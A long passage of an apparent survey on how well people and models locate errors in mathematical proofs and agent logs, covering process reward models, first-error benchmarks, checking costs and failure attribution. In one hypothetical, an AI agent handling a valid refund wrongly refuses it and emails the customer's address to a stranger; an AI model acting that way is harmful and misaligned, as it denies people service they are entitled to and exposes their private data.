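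*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K. The completers' labels were right for only 61% to 67% of steps, and larger completers did no better than small ones. When a second model removed completions that had succeeded by correcting the step being labelled, accuracy rose to between 67% and 71%. Sun and colleagues instead pass a step only if the completer's estimated chance of success after it is more than half of its chance when starting from the question alone, so a single completion that happens to correct an error is no longer enough for the step to pass.

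If a capable model reads the solution, no completions are needed. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on labels from completions and another on a reasoning model's judgements of the same solutions. When choosing among 64 candidate solutions to each MATH500 problem, the first model picked a correct one for 76.0% of problems and the second for 78.6%. They also found the judgements faster to produce.

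### Paying for a grade or for a check of every part

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives prices for two ways of checking the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, with eight runs per solution and GPT-5.4 mini as the checker. Asking for a grade in a single call cost $30.07, or 1.9 cents per solution per run. The second method rewrites the solution in a more formal style, checks it block by block, and then calibrates the verdicts on the steps in a further pass. The block checks cost $91.70 and the calibration $36.40. Without the cost of the rewriting, that is 8 cents per solution per run, more than four times the price of the grade. According to the paper, spending more computation on the single grade doesn't produce the same improvement as the second method.

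Both prices are trivial beside the roughly 500 hours that human experts spent on labelling the same 200 solutions.

The number of judgements needed to produce a list also depends on how many flaws the checker suspects. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares repeated overall judgements, from 1 to 64 per solution, with a method that breaks the solution into parts, proposes individual errors and then validates each one with up to 16 votes. A checker that proposes five errors can therefore trigger 80 further judgements. False alarms take as much work to validate as real errors, so a checker that raises many of them can require many votes even when the solution is sound.

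A check that uses more compute may still be worthwhile if it catches enough mistakes. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* with a system that rewrites a model's answer as a chain of small steps, has other models judge each step, attempts repairs, and then certifies the answer or declines to. They used open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The system averaged 44,761 output tokens and 71,628 input tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 and 795 for a single attempt. That is 8.5 times as many output tokens and 19 times as many tokens in total.

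On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the strongest configuration was right 56.3% of the time before checking. Of the answers it certified, 87.6% were right, but it certified only 35% of attempts. Accuracy rose more on the 2025 AIME, from 48.9% before checking to 94.7% among certified answers, though the second figure is based on only 19 certified answers in 90 attempts. On MATH500 problems, where the models were already right at least 93% of the time, checking raised accuracy by at most 4.8 points and left 13% to 27% of attempts without a certified answer.

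Gupta and colleagues then used about the same number of output tokens to solve each GPQA question eight times, accepting an answer only if all eight attempts agreed. This method also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The step checker's accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show that either method is better. With 30 attempts, and agreement required only among those that gave an answer, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right, using 1.57 times as many tokens as the step checker.

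Voting doesn't show an author which step is wrong, whereas the step checker returns a chain of reasoning that someone can inspect. But when a separate model audited all 105 certified GPQA chains without the answer key, it accepted 71. It rejected 25 chains whose final answer was correct, and nobody has established how many of those rejections were justified.

Some of the money also went on work that no judge saw. In a diagnostic run on 100 problems with a weaker configuration, 12 attempts crashed, and 67 of the other 88 ended without reaching a judge, mostly because the model that rewrote the answer produced an invalid chain. Stronger models would probably waste less. Gupta and colleagues didn't test grading the whole solution in one call with the same token budget, so their figures don't show whether judging every step is better value than a plain grade.

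## How reliably can people and models find the first error?

Stopping at the first error saves effort only if the checker names the right step, and experts often name different ones. Before their main study of physics solutions, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently mark the same 18 model-written solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if a neighbouring step counted as a match. The biggest source of disagreement was exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then drops it. The researchers decided not to count a dropped approach as an error unless it contained a false claim.

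Even with that rule settled, the labels still differed. In the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, debated every solution to produce a second set of labels. For solutions in both sets, the labels agreed 79% of the time on whether there was an error. When both labels marked a step, it was the same step 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choice. The lead author then resolved the disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models.

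Mathematicians have similar trouble. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution, along with a reference solution, to three experts with doctoral-level training. If the three disagreed, more experts joined until three gave the same answer. The researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because five experts weren't enough. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts were unanimous on 88% of the flawless ones but only 54% of the flawed ones. Part of that gap is expected, because experts who agree that a solution is flawed can still disagree about where the first error is. The first three experts agreed on a little under half of all the solutions, including the discarded ones.

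Discarding solutions also makes the test easier than ordinary checking, because it removes many whose first error is hard to identify.

Discussion may resolve some of these cases. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set the same task in *LSR-Ben* on 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Annotators who disagreed read each other's reasons and could change their answers over two rounds. The discard rate was about 15%, though the problems and the annotators' training also differed from those in ProcessBench.

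### Noticing an error and locating it

Experts disagree so much that a model's low score could partly reflect bad labels. Without an answer key, the eight models in the physics study located the error exactly in only 26% of cases on average. They missed the error altogether in 38% of cases, objected to a later step in 21% and to an earlier one in 15%. The average includes some weak models, so it understates what the best checkers can do.

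Yeadon and colleagues checked how much unclear labels contributed to the shortfall. The average rose to 38% on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label had all picked the same step. The errors in these solutions are presumably also the most obvious, so unclear labels explain at most part of the shortfall.

Most of the wrong locations weren't near misses either. Accepting a neighbouring step raised the average from 0.26 to 0.37, but a wider target is also easier to hit by luck. To correct for this, the researchers calculated how often each model would be right if it flagged the same solutions but chose the step at random. If L is the observed score and c the score from random placement, the corrected score is

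(L − c) / (1 − c)

The corrected score is (accuracy − c) / (1 − c), where c is the accuracy expected from guessing. It is 0 for random placement and 1 for perfect location. When only the exact step counts, c is about 0.08, so the score is (0.26 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 0.20. When neighbouring steps also count, c is about 0.21 and the score is again 0.20. Accepting neighbouring steps therefore helped the models no more than it would have helped someone guessing.

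The models did worse when they saw the solution one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and the first step they objected to counted as their answer. They located the first error exactly 20% of the time, down from 26%, and missed 42% of errors, up from 38%. This matters for anyone who wants a checker to interrupt a model before it finishes.

The experiment doesn't show which change made the results worse. Hiding later steps removes evidence, since a wrong final result is often a sign of an earlier error. Judging every step separately also gives the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. A checker that wrongly objects to 3% of sound steps, independently each time, would flag about 31% of sound 12-step solutions (1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 0.31). Good checkers can avoid this, as Fable 5 still passed about 97% of the sound solutions.

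### What a reference answer adds

Many tests of checkers supply the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues varied how much the models knew about it.

| What the model saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact location |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no answer | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Whole solution, no answer | 0.637 | 0.261 |
| Whole solution and an answer described as unverified | 0.712 | 0.291 |
| Whole solution and an answer described as correct | 0.796 | 0.379 |
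| The correct answer, after a first verdict without it | 0.783 | 0.418 |

The answer helped the models notice errors mainly when the solution's own answer was wrong. On those solutions, recall rose by 30 percentage points between the second and fourth rows. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a reasoning error, recall fell by 8 points (95% interval −20 to +3). The study therefore found no sign that the answer helped on these solutions, but 24 are too few to establish that it hurt.

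A checker that has the correct answer can tell that a solution is wrong by comparing the two answers, but it still has to locate the error. When the models had the correct answer, they missed only 17% of errors, but they flagged too late a step in 35% of flawed solutions, up from 21%. They may have been working backwards from the wrong conclusion. In the pen-shop example, a checker given the correct profit of 112 dollars might flag step 4, where 92 appears, and overlook the multiplication error in step 2.

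Yeadon and colleagues then tested this dependence by telling seven of the models that the wrong final answers in 82 solutions were correct. The share of solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. The stronger models were just as easy to mislead. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer but only 19% when given the false one.

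The false answers even made models drop errors they had already located. In 177 cases, a model had named the right step when shown no answer. Models passed the solution in 1% of these cases when shown the true answer and in 55% when shown the false one.

The reverse also happened when the researchers supplied wrong answers, taken from another model's attempts, for 50 sound solutions. Flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new objections were to a step in the middle of the argument. A reader would see a specific complaint about, say, step 5, with nothing to indicate that it came from a bad answer key.

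Answer keys can be wrong. The physics problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. The researchers reviewed 99 of them closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or didn't make physical sense. They corrected these 16 before the main tests.

A fully worked reference solution gives a checker more to compare against than a bare answer does. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first error in solutions that all contained one. In the first version of the task, the model saw only the problem and the flawed solution. In the second, it also saw a reference solution. In the third, it first rewrote the reference solution to follow the flawed one as closely as possible, then used that corrected version to find the error. The table gives the share of errors that four of the models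 located in 2,077 competition-level solutions from PRM800K. Guessing a step at random would locate 9.5%.

| Model | Flawed solution only | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

The corrected version helps because it keeps the author's method, which makes the first place it differs from the original easier to see. A reference solution may use a different method with different intermediate numbers, so its steps may not match the ones being checked.

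Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the original mistake in its "corrected" version and then added false deductions later to reach the right answer, even though it could solve the same problems correctly on its own. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's attempt at it. The models tended to flag misunderstandings of the question well after they occurred, but placed calculation mistakes too early about as often as too late.

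All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are probably too low for current ones. Matching the reference solution to the author's method may also help less as models get better at aligning two different solutions.

### Scores in mathematics

ProcessBench made finding the first error a standard test, which later researchers copied. In the original results, GPT-4o scored a balanced F1 of 61.9 out of 100, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9. Both did worse on harder problems. GPT-4o fell from 79.2 on grade-school questions to 53.5 on the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, and o1-mini fell from 93.2 to 82.4.

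*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same solutions. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9, Fable 5.1 scored 84.7, Opus 5 scored 84.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. *LeanPRM* asked for a label on every step, with every step after the first error marked wrong, while Zheng and colleagues asked only for the position of the error, so these scores don't mean that checkers have become worse since o1-mini.

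ProcessBench may no longer separate strong checkers very well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on PRM800K, and it scored 83.0, nearly as high as Opus 5. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of their ProcessBench labels may be wrong, especially on the olympiad-level problems, and wrong labels would lower even a perfect checker's score.

Process reward models that score steps without writing out reasoning often do worse. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built one that estimates the chance that a step breaks a sound argument and the chance that it repairs a broken one. It scored 65.8 on ProcessBench, and 64.5 without the repair estimate. The small difference makes sense, because a later repair doesn't change where the first error is.

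Different types of checker also make different mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that, on science and logic problems, general-purpose models tended to report too many errors, while process reward models tended to miss errors. Both types were worse at detecting errors in these problems than in mathematics.

Hard2Verify shows how much a good score on shorter problems can mislead. Pandit and colleagues built it from recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, and their experts took 90 minutes on average to grade each solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5, locating the first error in 2 of the 158 flawed solutions.

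Even GPT-5, the strongest checker in that study, scored about 20 points lower at finding the first error than at judging the whole solution, though the two scores came from separate prompts. There was still a gap when both answers came from the same set of step-by-step labels. GPT-5 flagged at least one step in 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it flagged was the right one in only 107. In the other 41, an author who trusted the report would have started the repair in the wrong place.

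The share of errors a checker misses also depends on who wrote the solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed the largest share of wrong steps in solutions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini was worst at finding its own mistakes. Both missed the smallest share in solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three models that wrote solutions.

For four newer models, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report only whole-solution results on Hard2Verify. Fable 5.1 had the highest balanced accuracy, at 86.0%. GPT-5 scored 89.7% in the original study, but the prompts differed here too, so the two figures can't be ranked.

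LeanPRM-Bench, a test by the same researchers, gives a better idea of how well newer models locate errors in proofs. It contains 200 proofs, half of them flawed, and a model gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Every step after the first error counts as wrong, so the model in effect has to identify the first error or recognize that there isn't one. Opus 5 did this for 80.3% of the proofs, Fable 5.1 for 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol for 75.3% and Sonnet 5 for 71.7%.

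In one set of runs, all four models failed on the same 26 proofs. Step 5 of one of these proofs claimed that a set of 1,985 whole numbers contained a certain number of pairs, citing an induction that the proof didn't carry out. Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected it but put the first error at step 6. All four models also accepted a proof that stopped before reaching its conclusion. The marking rule counts the last step of such a proof as wrong, although nothing in that step is false.

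### Asking for the location or for a label on every step

A model can be asked for the position of the first error, or it can label every step so that the first one it marks wrong is taken as the answer. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it hurt Seed-OSS-36B.

Pandit and colleagues' explanation was that labelling makes a model inspect each step more closely. The published accuracy rates allow a partial test, because they show how each model did on the 42 flawless solutions and the 158 flawed ones.

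| Checker | Prompt | Flawless solutions passed, out of 42 | First errors located, out of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | position only | 33 | 99 |
| GPT-5 | label every step | 36 | 107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | position only | 22 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | label every step | 34 | 81 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | position only | 37 | 48 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | label every step | 41 | 32 |

GPT-5 fits the explanation, since it improved on both kinds of solution, but Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't. When Gemini labelled every step, it located slightly fewer errors, and its whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms. Seed-OSS-36B also raised fewer false alarms, but it missed a third of the errors it had located before.

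The other models mostly follow the same pattern. Of the 23 models that Pandit and colleagues tested with both prompts, 19 passed more flawless solutions when they labelled every step, but only 10 located more errors. The prompt seems to have worked by making most models more lenient, since closer inspection would probably have led more of them to find additional errors. Leniency improves balanced F1 for a model that raised many false alarms, such as Gemini, but lowers it for one that already missed most errors.

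The wording may be responsible. In the direct prompt, the model's task is to identify the first incorrect step, which suggests that there is one, although the answer −1 is also allowed. In the other prompt, the task is to judge whether each step is correct, which doesn't presuppose an error. Nobody has tested this explanation. A simple test would be to ask the model first whether the solution contains an error and only then where it is.

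There are also few flawless solutions, so each one changes a model's accuracy on them by 2.4 percentage points. GPT-5 judged only three more of them correctly, which could be due to chance. Gemini's gain of twelve is less likely to be.

There is better evidence that careful reading helps in general. When Pandit and colleagues let gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model, reason for longer, its balanced F1 on step labels rose from 59.7 to 70.9. When they instead took a majority vote over up to 16 quick attempts, the result was barely better than a single quick attempt. They think one long attempt helps more than many short ones because a checker has to work through the steps in order.

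### When an unjustified step counts as an error

A first-error test accepts only one answer, so a checker can also lose points by applying a different rule from the people who wrote the labels. If step 2 of a proof makes a true claim without justifying it and step 5 makes a false one, a strict marker names step 2, while a marker who tolerates harmless gaps may name step 5.

This difference can have a large effect on scores. Suppose a strict checker never makes a mistake by its own rule, but in a lenient test, 15% of the flawed solutions have a harmless gap before the labelled error and 10% of the sound ones have a harmless gap somewhere. The checker would score 85% on the flawed solutions and 90% on the sound ones, giving it a balanced F1 of 87 instead of 100.

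Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think something like this happened to their own checkers. The checkers' training labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. A language model writes each step of a proof in prose, along with a formal version that Lean checks. The first step whose formal version fails counts as the first error. A second model discards failures that seem to come only from the formal code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, which the researchers used to train the checkers to read only the prose.

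They trained two copies of the same 4-billion-parameter model for the same number of updates, one on these proofs and one on PRM800K.

| Training data | Hard2Verify, whole-solution balanced accuracy | ProcessBench, balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.1 | 74.3 |
| PRM800K | 63.1 | 83.0 |
| LeanPRM | 72.8 | 74.9 |

Training on LeanPRM produced the better checker of olympiad solutions but hardly improved the ProcessBench score. The researchers attribute most of the ProcessBench gap to different rules about missing justification. Their labels mark the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. A checker trained on the Lean labels should therefore flag an error too early by ProcessBench's standard.

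The researchers looked for early objections at three points in a longer training run, after 532, 1,282 and 1,332 updates. The checker objected before the labelled step in 158 ProcessBench solutions at the first point, 236 at the second and 379 at the third. ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions, so if the counts cover all of them, the share rose from 7% to 17%. But the training data had also changed between the first two points, and the researchers say they haven't tested their explanation directly.

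Wrong training labels could produce the same pattern. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit a sample of failing steps without seeing their labels. It judged 13 of 30 steps labelled "unjustified assumptions" to be both correct and justified, along with 13 of 30 labelled as invalid inequality bounds. Many of these were probably sound steps whose formal version had failed for technical reasons. A checker that learns from such labels would object to sound steps, which would look just like strictness about justification. Familiarity may also contribute, since the short solutions in ProcessBench resemble those in PRM800K.

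Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest auditing the early objections. If most of them point to real gaps in the argument, the checker is applying a stricter rule, and its ProcessBench score understates its ability. If most point to sound, properly justified steps, they are ordinary false alarms.

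## Is the first error the one that matters?

A checker who stops at the first error may report a typo and never reach the false claim that ruins the argument. Take this attempt to prove that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 whenever p is a prime number greater than 3:

1. Since p is a prime greater than 3, it isn't divisible by 2 or 3.
2. Factorising gives p² − 1 = (p − 1)(q + 1).
3. Both factors are even, because p is odd, so their product is divisible by 4.
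4. One of the consecutive numbers p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it isn't p. So p² − 1 is divisible by 3.
5. Since p² − 1 is even and divisible by 3, it is divisible by 6.
6. Lemma: any number divisible by both a and b is divisible by ab.
7. Since p² − 1 is divisible by 4 and by 6, it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

The q in step 2 should be a p. The lemma in step 6 is false, because 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. It becomes true if a and b have no common factor, but then the author can only combine 4 with 3, which gives 12. To reach 24, she needs to add that one of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8.

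A checker that reports only the first error in this proof would report "step 2", which contains a typo. The author corrects one letter and has good reason to think she is finished. The report doesn't help someone deciding whether to rely on the proof either, because a step number alone doesn't show whether the error is a typo or a failed argument.

Here the first false step is step 2, and the first fatal error, one that invalidates the whole argument, is step 6. The theorem is true, so neither error led to a wrong result. In other work, a wrong result can come from yet another error, such as an arithmetic slip on the last line.

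The most harmful error may come after the first one. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent, a language model that can take actions, to handle a valid refund request. At step 3 the agent miscounts the customer's past orders, which affects nothing. At step 8 it misreads the refund policy and so refuses the refund. At step 11 it emails the customer's address to a stranger. The shop would most want to hear about step 11, because that error does the most harm.

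### Fatal and recoverable errors

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test of proof checking that separates fatal errors from minor ones. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. The researchers chose not to use first-error labels because models often make minor slips before a more serious error, so the first error may not determine whether the proof is valid.

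The experts read the whole proof and sort its errors into two kinds. A fatal error breaks the overall chain of reasoning or stops the proof from establishing its conclusion. Examples are proving only one direction of an equivalence, or treating a necessary condition as sufficient. A recoverable error is a local flaw that the author can repair with a small correction or extra justification, without changing the main strategy.

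One of their examples is a proof that, among smooth closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. Step 9 shows that the circle is the only candidate for a minimum and concludes that it is the minimum, without proving that a minimum exists. This is the first fatal error, and a checker that reported only the first error would have stopped at step 5 and missed it.

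In these annotations, the experts record the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it, but they don't have to record anything after it. Kong and colleagues don't say how many proofs had a recoverable first error, so it's hard to tell how often reporting only the first error would have misled anyone.

The researchers scored each checker in two ways. The first score depends only on whether the checker accepted or rejected the proof. For the second, another model compares the checker's reasons with the experts' notes. A correct rejection earns full marks if the checker found all the relevant errors without serious false alarms, 0.75 if it found the fatal error but missed smaller ones, and 0.5 if it missed the fatal error.

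| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Judging the reasons lowered the eleven checkers' balanced F1 by 9.0 points on average. The drop would have been larger if rejecting a proof for the wrong reason had earned nothing instead of half marks. But some of the drop comes from checkers that found the fatal error and missed a typo. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.75 per correct rejection, which could mean that it always found the fatal error but missed a smaller one, or that it wrote a perfect report half the time and gave the wrong reason the other half.

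A proof counts as correct only if it has neither kind of error, so the proof about p² − 1 would still count as incorrect if the q were its only flaw. This affects the scores, because in 11 of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, the error it missed was a reference to the wrong earlier step or lemma. Many mathematicians would have accepted those proofs and mentioned the slip.

GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, while a weaker model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 but accepted 251 invalid ones. The researchers attribute 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 mistaken rejections to excessive strictness. It objected to omitted routine steps, equivalent formulations and unimportant choices of notation. If a checker reports only the first error, an objection like these can hide a real error later in the proof. It would help if the checker could mark which of its objections are fatal, but the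 test doesn't measure this. The prompt calls for a list of errors but not for a rating of how serious they are.

The expert notes helped train a better checker. Kong and colleagues started from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and first compared rewarding only correct verdicts with rewarding both correct verdicts and correct reasons. They kept the reward for both, then added the other components one at a time, testing each on 94 held-out proofs.

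| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| … with more difficult annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| … with repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| … accepting only if eight checks all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
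| GPT-5.5, highest effort, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding good reasons improved the verdicts a little. The largest gain came from adding proofs that models had repaired by following the experts' suggested corrections. The earlier training data consisted mostly of flawed proofs, and the checker had learned to reject too much. Running eight checks and accepting only unanimous approvals caught more invalid proofs but rejected slightly more valid ones. With 94 proofs, though, a difference of two or three points may reflect only a few proofs.

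### The case for reporting the first error anyway

Yeadon and colleagues labelled the first false step in physics solutions rather than the step most responsible for the answer, because identifying the responsible step needs "a second and less reliable judgement". In the p² − 1 proof, everyone will agree that the q is wrong, but experts might disagree about the lemma. One might call it fatal because the proof never establishes the factor of 8, while another might call it recoverable because a single sentence would supply it. Kong and colleagues sent uncertain cases to further discussion but don't report how often their experts agreed on what was fatal.

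Early mistakes may also do more damage, because more of the work depends on them. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with AIME problems in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They sampled 64 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and kept the 38 problems that it solved sometimes but not always. Then they made the model answer after only the first step of each solution. Where this early answer was wrong, the final answers were 40% less accurate on average. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest.

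This is weaker support for first-error reports than it may seem, because the study is about the opening step and a first error can occur anywhere. An opening step can also lead to a wrong early answer because it is incomplete, even if nothing in it is false.

In a second experiment, Liao and colleagues planted real mistakes. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and changed any remaining mention of the answer by 1 or 10. They then used this text as the opening of a new attempt. The 7-billion-parameter model was right 94.8% of the time after an unaltered opening and 28.5% of the time after an altered one. The accuracy of Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested this way, fell from 100% to 78.7%.

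An early mistake can ruin what follows, although the larger model usually recovered. But the planted mistake was a wrong value for the answer, which is much more serious than a mistyped letter. The experiment also compares a good opening with a bad one, so it doesn't show that a mistake does more harm early than late. The result is a good reason to catch substantial mistakes early, but not to stop reading at the first error, however small.

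### Which step made the agent fail?

People who debug AI agents often search the log of the agent's steps for the error that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this task into a test called Who&When, with 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

They call a mistake in a failed run a "decisive error" if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted so that they are correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

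Under a literal reading of this definition, the decisive error is nearly always the first mistake. Everything before that mistake is sound, so correcting it and every later step should make the run succeed. This holds even if the agent noticed the mistake and repaired it two steps later. The annotators evidently read the definition more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the most severe mistakes, and admit that severity can be subjective. The three expert annotators spent 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

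In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) annotated 50 failed agent runs and found 381 local errors, of which only 50, one per run, were decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331. Another 7% stayed in place without affecting anything, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count. The remaining 31%, about two per run, persisted to the end. So even without the repaired and harmless errors, a failed run usually contains other errors besides the decisive one.

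When no single correction would have made the run succeed, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Two errors can still tie, as in the pen-shop answer, where correcting either the revenue or the costs alone leaves the profit 10 dollars too low.

An agent can also fail without taking any step that makes failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* by replaying customer-service runs against a fresh copy of the database. They looked for the earliest change by the agent after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a change. In most of the others, the agent gave up while success was still possible.

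That share depends heavily on the task and the agent. For one model, it was 2.3% on retail tasks and 36.4% on airline tasks, while a different model reached 87.4% on a newer set of telecom tasks. Where there was no such step, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of their five main test sets.

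Experts may also disagree about what the agents should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts were asked to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, for example, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

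In and colleagues conclude that a failure often has several reasonable explanations, and they rank the steps by how many experts marked them. But they deliberately gave the experts no guidance on how to judge a step. Qi and colleagues asked for the earliest mistake responsible for the failure and told annotators to ignore mistakes that were repaired. Their three annotators agreed almost perfectly on customer-service runs (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less well on long coding runs (0.67). The two studies also used different logs, but some of the disagreement among In's experts probably comes from the question they were asked.

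Models were very bad at finding the decisive step in 2025. The best accuracy Zhang and colleagues reported was 53.5% for the responsible agent and 14.2% for the step, both with GPT-4o. On the shorter logs, always naming the first step scores about 16%. Newer models do much better, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table shows both sets of results alongside those of Qi and colleagues, whose TrajDebug method finds local errors, tracks whether the agent repaired them, and chooses among the unrepaired ones.

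| Logs | Checker | Decisive step named exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, up to 10 steps | GPT-4o | 15.3% |
| Who&When, up to 10 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| Who&When, 5 to 130 steps | GPT-4o | 8.8% |
| Who&When, 5 to 130 steps | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Customer service, 29 steps on average | TrajDebug | 52.8% |
| Coding, 120 steps on average | TrajDebug | 24.4% |

For the GPT-4o figures, the model read the log one step at a time without the correct answer. The newer figures for the longer Who&When logs are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably come from only 28 logs. Length remains a serious problem. When Qi and colleagues simply asked models to name the step in the coding runs, the best model was right 17.4% of the time.

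An approximate location may be enough for a person who plans to read that part of the log anyway. When GPT-4o read the longer Who&When logs all at once, it named the exact step about 4% of the time but came within five steps of it 43% of the time.

### Listing every fault in a log

A search for the decisive error starts from a failure, so it can't be used on a run that succeeded despite serious mistakes. It would also miss the leaked address in the refund example, because the leak didn't cause the refusal. A list of faults covers both cases. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists the faults in 2,790 runs by research agents, which weren't selected for wrong final answers. Annotators found at least one faulty passage in 67.7% of the runs.

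*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) records the type, location and impact of each error, along with the evidence for it. Its 148 logs come from web research and software repair and contain 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per log. Labelling and checking a log took nearly two hours of human work.

The impact ratings matter because many of the faults are small. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the list. The annotators gave a low impact rating when one agent printed the first 20 characters of a directory listing instead of the first 20 entries, and a high one when another said it would call a search agent but only printed the request. Failures of outside services were rare in these logs, so a count of errors would give them almost no weight, but Deshpande and colleagues point out that agents often can't recover from them.

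Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the eight models tested. It found 54.6% of the error locations in the web-research logs and 23.8% in the coding logs. When it also had to name the right type of error, it scored 18.3% and 5.0%. These figures date from early 2025, and newer models would presumably do better, as they do on Who&When. The figures can't be compared directly with the scores for decisive steps, because this test requires a checker to find several faults per log and classify each one.

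Later papers give conflicting descriptions of the combined score for location and type, so it isn't clear what it measures. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes it as the share of annotated faults that the checker recovers, which is recall. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the share of reported faults that match an annotation, which is precision. A checker that reports fifty faults in a log with six real ones could have very high recall, but its precision couldn't exceed 12%.

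## How complete is a list of flaws, and how much of it is false?

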